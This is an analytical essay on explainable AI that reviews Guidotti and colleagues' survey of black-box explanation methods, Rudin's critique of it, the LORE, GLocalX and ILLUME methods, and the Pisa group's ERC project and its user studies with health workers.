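According to the survey's abstract, gaining interpretability "sometimes" means losing accuracy, which is compatible with Rudin's evidence. Older results are mixed. On Craven and Shavlik's heart disease data, a tree learned directly from the records was over 13 points less accurate than the neural network, which seems to count against Rudin. But Trepan's tree, which imitated the network, came within three points of it. The hospital could have used that tree and discarded the network, so a competitive interpretable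 model did exist, though finding it required a black box.

The main reply to Rudin is that the people who need an explanation often did not choose the model. ProPublica's journalists could not replace COMPAS, and the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract could not make Dun & Bradstreet adopt a rule list. She needed to know how the company had used her data to produce her score, which a new model could not have shown. Guidotti and colleagues had this situation in mind when they described "reverse engineering", in which an outsider reconstructs a model's logic from its outputs, usually without the training data.

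This reply works for auditors, journalists and customers, but not for a bank choosing a new lending model, which is the case Rudin was addressing. She is right that the bank should try an interpretable model first. Her argument is weaker for images and text, where there were fewer interpretable alternatives. None of the survey's ten transparent methods was specifically for either. Researchers, including Rudin's group, have since built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes.

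Gilpin and colleagues start from a different position but raise a concern similar to one of hers. They consider it unethical to use a simplified description to win the trust of people who cannot understand its limitations. A lender with a persuasive explanation tool might feel less pressure to replace a bad model, and making the explanations more faithful to the model would not remove the incentive to keep it.

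### Competing taxonomies

Later surveys have divided the field in many other ways. Vilone and Longo (2020) sorted the literature into reviews, theories and notions, methods, and evaluation, so all 74 methods in the 2018 survey would fall into the methods cluster. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* sorts methods by the form of their output, which is close to what Guidotti and colleagues meant by an explanator. Surveys also differ in terminology. As Bodria and colleagues report, a 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta and others uses "interpretability" for a passive property of a model and "explainability" for the active steps someone takes to clarify it.

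In 2022 Timo Speith reviewed such schemes in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*. He found that some authors classify methods by how they work, others by what they produce, and others by more abstract properties, such as whether they are local or global. He doubted that any one approach was sufficient, and suggested a combined taxonomy, a database of methods, or a decision tree to help people choose one. Schwalbe and Finzel built a combined taxonomy in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), drawing on more than 50 earlier surveys.

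The disagreement over how to sort methods seems mostly harmless, because a lawyer asking what a customer is owed and an engineer looking for software that works on X-rays need the same methods sorted differently. But it makes findings harder to compare across surveys, since "most methods are local" could be true under one scheme and false under another.

Bodria and colleagues, from the same Pisa group, later wrote that they had decided to "rewrite the taxonomy" to put data type first. Readers start with the kind of data they have and then choose a form of explanation. For tables, they can choose rules or feature importance. For images, the choices include saliency maps and concept attribution, which measures, for instance, how much the label "zebra" depends on stripes. For text, they include highlighted words and scores for how the words relate to one another. Prototypes and counterfactuals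 are available for all three.

This change is sensible because the type of data closely predicted the form of explanation in the 2018 tables. It is also more practical, since people usually know what data they have before they know which formal problem they want to solve. The journal version also improved on the original survey's method. It describes a keyword search of Scopus, followed by a search through citations.

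Each method is still labelled as built-in or post-hoc, global or local, and agnostic or specific to one type of model, but model inspection is no longer a category. Some labels are inconsistent with the earlier work. Bodria and colleagues label Trepan as specific to one type of model, although the 2018 survey explained that it can work on any. They label layer-wise relevance propagation as agnostic, although it works by passing scores backwards through a network's layers. CORDIS presents just two categories, post-hoc explanation and models that are interpretable by design.

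### Language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit the survey's definitions poorly. Guidotti and colleagues define a predictor as a function that returns a single label or number, but a language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model chooses each token from a fixed list, so one could treat each choice as a classification and ask why the model chose "refuse" over "accept". Explaining every choice this way would still not explain why a 200-word reply gave the advice it did.

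Of the survey's categories, model explanation applies least well to a system that answers questions on any subject, because a decision tree small enough to read cannot imitate such a system. Someone could still build a surrogate for one narrow use of a language model, such as sorting loan applications, but it would explain only that use.

Outcome explanation still makes sense as a goal, but the survey's eight explanators don't include written reasons, and people now often ask a chatbot to explain its own answer. Gilpin and colleagues included written reasons under explanation-producing systems. They pointed out that one such system generated its explanations after the network had already made its decision. The survey requires an explanation to be both understandable and an accurate proxy for whatever produced the answer, and an explanation generated afterward can be clear and convincing without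 being accurate.

In *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2024), Zhao and colleagues first separate models that developers have fine-tuned for a particular task from models that users direct with prompts. They keep the distinction between local and global explanations as a secondary division. A fine-tuned model can behave much like an ordinary classifier, so many older methods still apply. With a prompted model, researchers also want to know how it learns from examples in the prompt, or what role its written reasoning plays, and the survey's four problems were not designed for those questions.

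Model inspection has remained the most relevant of the survey's categories, even though the Pisa group dropped it. One of the survey's two text-only entries is a 2017 study by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI, who trained a network to predict the next character in product reviews and found that a single neuron tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Much current work on language models continues this kind of search on a far larger scale. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey and colleagues describe two main strategies. Researchers can break a network into parts and work out what each does, or start from a concept and look for where the network represents it. Both would count as model inspection under Definition 4.3.

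## What the ERC project took from the survey

Guidotti and colleagues ended the survey with open questions. Researchers still did not agree on what an explanation is or which properties it must have, and nobody had seriously tried to measure how well people understand an explanation. The table matches these questions, and the narrower ones the survey raised, with the closest aim Giannotti stated for her project, XAI, in CORDIS's *Justifying AI decision making*.

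| Question left open in the survey | Closest aim in the grant |
|---|---|
| What counts as an explanation | A language for explanations, made of logic rules with a statistical and causal reading |
| How to measure comprehensibility | An infrastructure through which users assess explanations |
| Black boxes that use features the observer doesn't know about | No separate aim, though the project description mentions revealing which data a system used |
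| Having only a fixed file of past decisions, with no way to query the model | "Crowdsensing" of decision data, in which many people contribute records |
| Explaining recommendations | None |
| Training a model on explanations | None |

The survey's example of the last of these was a program that learned to play a Mario game from explanations instead of logs of earlier games, but Giannotti proposed nothing similar.

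The grant, number 834756, was worth €2.5 million over five years, according to KDD Lab's *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti*. The lab's project page dates the project from September 2019 to September 2024, but the final reporting period ran until 30 September 2025. Giannotti also planned to work on causal explanations, an ethical and legal framework, and case studies in health and fraud detection.

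Her proposal opens with an example of hidden features. A wealthy friend asks his bank for a credit card and gets a very low limit, which nobody at the bank can explain. After a long investigation, he learns that an algorithm lowered his score because the previous owner of his house had bad credit, a reason he could not have found in an explanation based only on his own application.

### Explaining each case, then merging the explanations

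The link between the survey and the grant is a position paper from June 2018. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) proposed to explain a model one case at a time and then combine the results. The grant's objectives repeat, almost word for word, much of the abstract of a shorter version they published, *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems* (2019).

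They complained that existing global rules tend to be either too crude to match the black box or too long to read. Local methods such as LIME avoid this problem, but they don't provide a substitute for the whole model. LIME has a global extension, SP-LIME, which *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) describes as a way to find the overall importance of each feature. But a list of important features can't be used to decide a new case, so SP-LIME doesn't provide a substitute for the model either.

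The proposal depends on three assumptions. The first is that explanations should be expressed in logic, because it is close to the language people reason in. The second is that the boundary between acceptance and refusal is probably simple near any one case, though it may be very complicated overall. The third is that similar cases probably have similar explanations, which can be combined into more general ones.

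Pedreschi and colleagues then describe how to build the global explanation:

1. Produce a local rule for every case in the training data, using the black box's answers as the labels.
2. Measure the distance between rules, from 0 for identical rules to 1 for rules with nothing in common.
3. Replace the two closest rules with one more general rule that covers both.
4. Repeat until a single rule remains, and record each merger in a tree diagram.
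5. Cut the diagram at the level that gives the best balance between fidelity and complexity.

In their test, the distance between two rules depended on how many applicants both rules covered. If one rule covers 60 applicants, another covers 50, and 40 fall under both, the rules share 40 of the 70 applicants they cover in total, so their distance is 1 − 40/70, or about 0.43.

Merging can reduce fidelity. Suppose one rule refuses people of 25 or under who want more than 5k, and another refuses people of 30 or under who want more than 8k. The narrowest single rule of this form that covers both refuses anyone of 30 or under who wants more than 5k. It also refuses a 28-year-old who wants 6k, even if the black box would accept him. Choosing the final cut means weighing such errors against the benefit of a shorter list.

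Pedreschi and colleagues tried the method on the COMPAS data, which cover more than 10,000 people. The black box was a random forest that sorted people into high risk and low-to-medium risk, so the rules explained the forest and not Northpointe's secret score. Merging cut about 600 rules produced by LORE to about 50. The researchers report "comparable fidelity" to the unmerged rules and to a single decision tree, but give no figures, and they call the test preliminary. Fifty rules is still a lot to read, and because the rules decide by weighted vote, a person who matches one can't be sure of the outcome without checking the others.

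The position paper also introduces the term "explanation by design", which covers any case where a data scientist trains a model and supplies an explanation with it. The term is easy to confuse with the survey's "transparent box design", which involves no black box, but Pedreschi and colleagues explicitly allow the model to be a deep neural network. A bank that trains such a network and then explains it is therefore practising explanation by design, although in the survey's terms it is explaining a black box. Rudin objected to this practice, even though the term sounds like a description of her alternative.

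### Does a complicated boundary mean overfitting?

Local explanations can only work if the model's decision boundary near a case is simple enough for a small tree or rule to describe. Pedreschi and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that if the boundary were complicated around every training case, the model would probably be overfitted, meaning that it fits the accidents of its training data and does badly on new cases. Since they consider only models that generalise well, they conclude that the boundary can't usually be this complicated.

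Even if the argument is right, it only rules out models whose boundaries are complicated everywhere. A model could have simple boundaries around 90% of applicants and complicated ones around the rest, who would get poor explanations. A model with complicated boundaries could also predict well if loan losses really depended on an intricate combination of trade, region and season, and it had enough data to learn this.

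The survey cites findings that make overfitting a doubtful guide to how complicated a black box's decision boundary is. Image networks can fit random labels, yet networks of the same kind generalise well when the labels are real, so a model that can draw a very complicated boundary can still predict well. In another experiment, changes too small for people to see made an accurate network mislabel a picture. A boundary can therefore pass extremely close to a case the network gets right, though it may still be simple there. Neither finding refutes the assumption that boundaries are locally simple for tables of loan applicants, but both suggest that researchers should test it directly by checking how well a simple surrogate matches the black box around each case.

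### How LORE explains a refused loan

LORE, short for Local Rule-Based Explanations, is the project's main method for explaining single decisions. It predates the project by sixteen months. For the 22-year-old with no job and no car who wants 10k, it works as follows:

1. **Make neighbours.** LORE starts with two groups of 500 copies of the applicant. A genetic algorithm alters them over ten generations by swapping values between copies, replacing some values at random and keeping the best results. One group evolves towards similar applicants whom the lender also refuses, and the other towards similar applicants whom it accepts.
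2. **Grow a tree.** LORE trains a decision tree on the two groups, with the lender's answers as labels.
3. **Read off the rule.** The applicant's path through the tree gives the reason for the refusal, here his age, his lack of a job and the amount he wants.
4. **Find the counterfactual rules.** LORE looks at every path that ends in acceptance, counts the conditions the applicant fails and keeps the paths with the fewest.

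A score guides the genetic algorithm. For a neighbour *z* of the applicant *x* in the group of refusals, it is

[1 if b(z) = b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [1 if z = x],

where *d* is a distance between 0 and 1. A refused neighbour at distance 0.1 scores 1.9. An exact copy of the applicant scores only 1, and an accepted neighbour scores less than 1. For the other group, the first term rewards a different decision instead. The result is a balanced set of neighbours, densest near the boundary, whereas LIME's random changes may produce very few cases on the other side.

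The applicant gets two counterfactual rules, each requiring two changes. The lender would accept him if he were over 25 and asked for 5k or less, or if he worked as a clerk and owned a car. Guidotti and colleagues are not quite consistent, because they then say that being over 25 would be enough by itself. If so, LORE should have returned only that change.

Counting changes also doesn't show whether a person can make them. In the paper's COMPAS example, one counterfactual changes an African-American defendant's race to Native American. That is useless as advice, but it would be valuable to an auditor looking for discrimination. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that nobody can lower their age or change their race, and suggests that users could add such knowledge to the method.

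### How closely LORE matched the black boxes

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on COMPAS, 1,000 German credit records and 48,842 census records labelled by income. They trained three types of black box on 80% of each data set and explained the decisions on the rest. The table shows how often each method's surrogate matched the black box's answer on the case being explained, with LORE first and LIME second.

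| Black box | German credit | COMPAS | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 92.5% / 88.0% | 94.1% / 82.6% | 90.1% / 82.4% |
| Neural network | 98.0% / 100% | 98.7% / 90.2% | 91.8% / 99.8% |
| Support vector machine | 100% / 96.6% | 99.7% / 90.0% | 98.5% / 98.7% |

LORE did better than LIME in six of the nine comparisons, although the test favored LIME in one respect by using its best score from several explanation lengths. These results give some support to the assumption about simple boundaries, because LORE's trees were only about five levels deep. But on the census data with a random forest, the tree still disagreed with the black box on one case in ten, so it couldn't explain the black box's decision in those cases.

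LORE's average fidelity was 0.993 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this is less impressive than it looks because it was measured on the same artificial neighbours used to train the tree. LIME's fidelity was lower and varied more, but its neighbours were more spread out, which probably made them harder to match.

They also compared LORE with Anchors, a method from LIME's creators that looks for a rule under which the prediction stays steady when other features change. LORE's rules covered more cases and were about as precise, although Anchors requires an estimated precision of at least 95% and LORE sets no minimum. Over ten runs of each method on the same case, LORE chose more consistent features. For support vector machines on the German data, the average overlap between the features in the rules was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors.

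The counterfactuals did much worse. For each counterfactual rule, LORE can construct an applicant who only just satisfies it. The tree accepts this applicant by definition, but the black box agreed only 59% of the time on average, so someone who followed the advice exactly would often be refused again. The other methods tested for generating neighbours did worse still, scoring between 35% and 50%. LORE could catch these failures by submitting each altered application to the black box before recommending it, since it already assumes unlimited queries.

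LORE's designers produced all these figures, and they left tests of whether people understand its explanations to future work. CORDIS states in the project's final report that LORE "outperforms competitors". The 2018 comparison supports this claim for the consistency of LORE's rules, but only partly for agreement with the black box.

### From GLocalX to ILLUME

The project developed the merging idea into GLocalX, which Setzu and colleagues published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) describes it as building a global explanation by merging similar local ones in a hierarchy. CORDIS lists two later variants. FLocalX uses fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true, and GLOR-FLEX is for models that several organisations train together without pooling their data.

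Local explainers often give different reasons for the same prediction, as noted in *CFIRE* (2025), which presents another way to merge local explanations. A global explanation from any such method could therefore depend on which local explainer supplied the rules, as well as on the black box.

The project also extended LORE to images and time series. For images, a neural network compresses each picture into a short code, LORE searches among the codes, and the network turns the results back into pictures. A slide in Giannotti's *The social dimensions of human-centered AI* (2023) shows a classifier labeling a photograph of skin as a harmless mole with 99.1% confidence. The explanation shows examples that get the same label and a similar image that the classifier would label as skin cancer.

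By 2025 the group was working in the opposite direction, from global to local. *Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) introduced ILLUME, which trains one surrogate for the whole model and adapts it to each case. The paper lists the faults of existing local explainers, such as LORE, as instability, heavy computation, sensitivity to settings and sometimes misleading results, and traces these mainly to the artificial neighbours. Yet CORDIS's final report lists the way LORE generates neighbours first among LORE's three strengths.

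ILLUME uses a neural network to produce a separate table of weights, *W*(*x*), for each case. The weights turn the applicant's features into a few new variables, *z* = *W*(*x*)*x*, and a single surrogate learns to predict the black box's answers from those variables. If the surrogate is a linear model with coefficients *β*, the importance of feature *j* for this applicant is

ψ_j = Σ_r β_r W_jr(x).

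Suppose two new variables have coefficients 2 and −1. If age has weights of 0.3 and 0.1 for one applicant, its importance is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. For another applicant, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.4, so its importance is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The same surrogate can therefore give age positive importance for one applicant and negative importance for another. However, a neural network produces the weights, and the explanation doesn't show why it produced those values.

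Piaggesi and colleagues tested ILLUME on 18 real data sets with three kinds of tree ensemble, and on artificial data where they knew the correct explanation. They report that it was more accurate, robust, faithful and efficient than existing methods. But its fidelity is hard to interpret, because when the surrogate disagrees with the black box about an applicant, ILLUME finds the most similar case where the two agree on the applicant's actual outcome and uses the explanation for that case instead. Piaggesi and colleagues call this "perfect fidelity", although the explanation was produced for someone else.

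### Explanations for health professionals

The survey had called for a measure of how comprehensible explanations are. The project's best-known user study instead measured how much an explanation changes what people do. For that study, *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) recruited 31 health workers online and analysed the answers of 28, including 20 nurses and five doctors.

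Each participant read a patient's history and estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future. They then saw an AI system's prediction and gave a second estimate. They did this for two similar patients, once with the prediction alone and once also with an explanation from Doctor XAI, which highlighted the past diagnoses that influenced the prediction. Giannotti describes Doctor XAI as LORE combined with an ontology, a structured catalogue of medical terms.

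The researchers calculated the weight of advice as the change in a participant's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the AI's answer. The AI always predicted a heart attack, which counted as 100%, so someone who moved from 40% to about 59% would have a weight of 0.31. The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002).

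Explanations did not significantly change participants' confidence, their stated trust in the system or their intention to use it. Many disliked the explanations, and one doctor wrote that they made deciding "a lengthy and arduous process". The explanations thus influenced people who found them unsatisfactory. Panigutti and colleagues link this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines.

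The study can't show whether this influence was good for patients, because the researchers used only cases where the AI was right. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a separate study in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language and was sometimes wrong. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the tool whether or not it was right, though the effect was much weaker among people with clinical training. These explanations came from a language model, so the result may not apply to Doctor XAI, but it shows why an explanation's influence is a poor measure of its quality.

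CORDIS reports that the project tested explanations with more than 200 health professionals, and it mentions the 2022 paper's award. That paper covers only 28 of those professionals. The larger figure may combine several studies, but the report doesn't break it down.

### The platform for sharing decisions

LORE requires unlimited queries to the black box, which neither an ordinary customer nor a journalist with only a file of past decisions can make. To help with this, Pedreschi and colleagues proposed "watchdog platforms" where people affected by automated decisions would share their records, with privacy protections, until there was enough evidence to work out how a company was profiling them. Giannotti included the idea in the grant as crowdsensing.

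The project reports having built a benchmarking library. According to CORDIS, the Watchdog platform runs on the project's software collection, XAI-Lib, and lets researchers compare explanation algorithms. This meets another of the grant's aims, the benchmarking infrastructure that Giannotti had promised. But the final report mentions no collection of citizens' records, and nothing else in it addresses the case where an outsider has only a fixed file.

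In 2018 Pedreschi and colleagues suggested looking for hidden features by combining rules with public data. Their example was Amazon's free same-day delivery, which in 2016 left out some minority neighbourhoods in American cities. An outsider might find a rule that a certain postcode gets no free delivery, learn from official statistics that the postcode is a minority neighbourhood, and derive a rule about minority neighbourhoods in general. The final report describes work on auditing and fairness, but again no method for discovering information that a black box obtained elsewhere, so Giannotti's friend would still have needed his long investigation to find out about the previous owner of his house.
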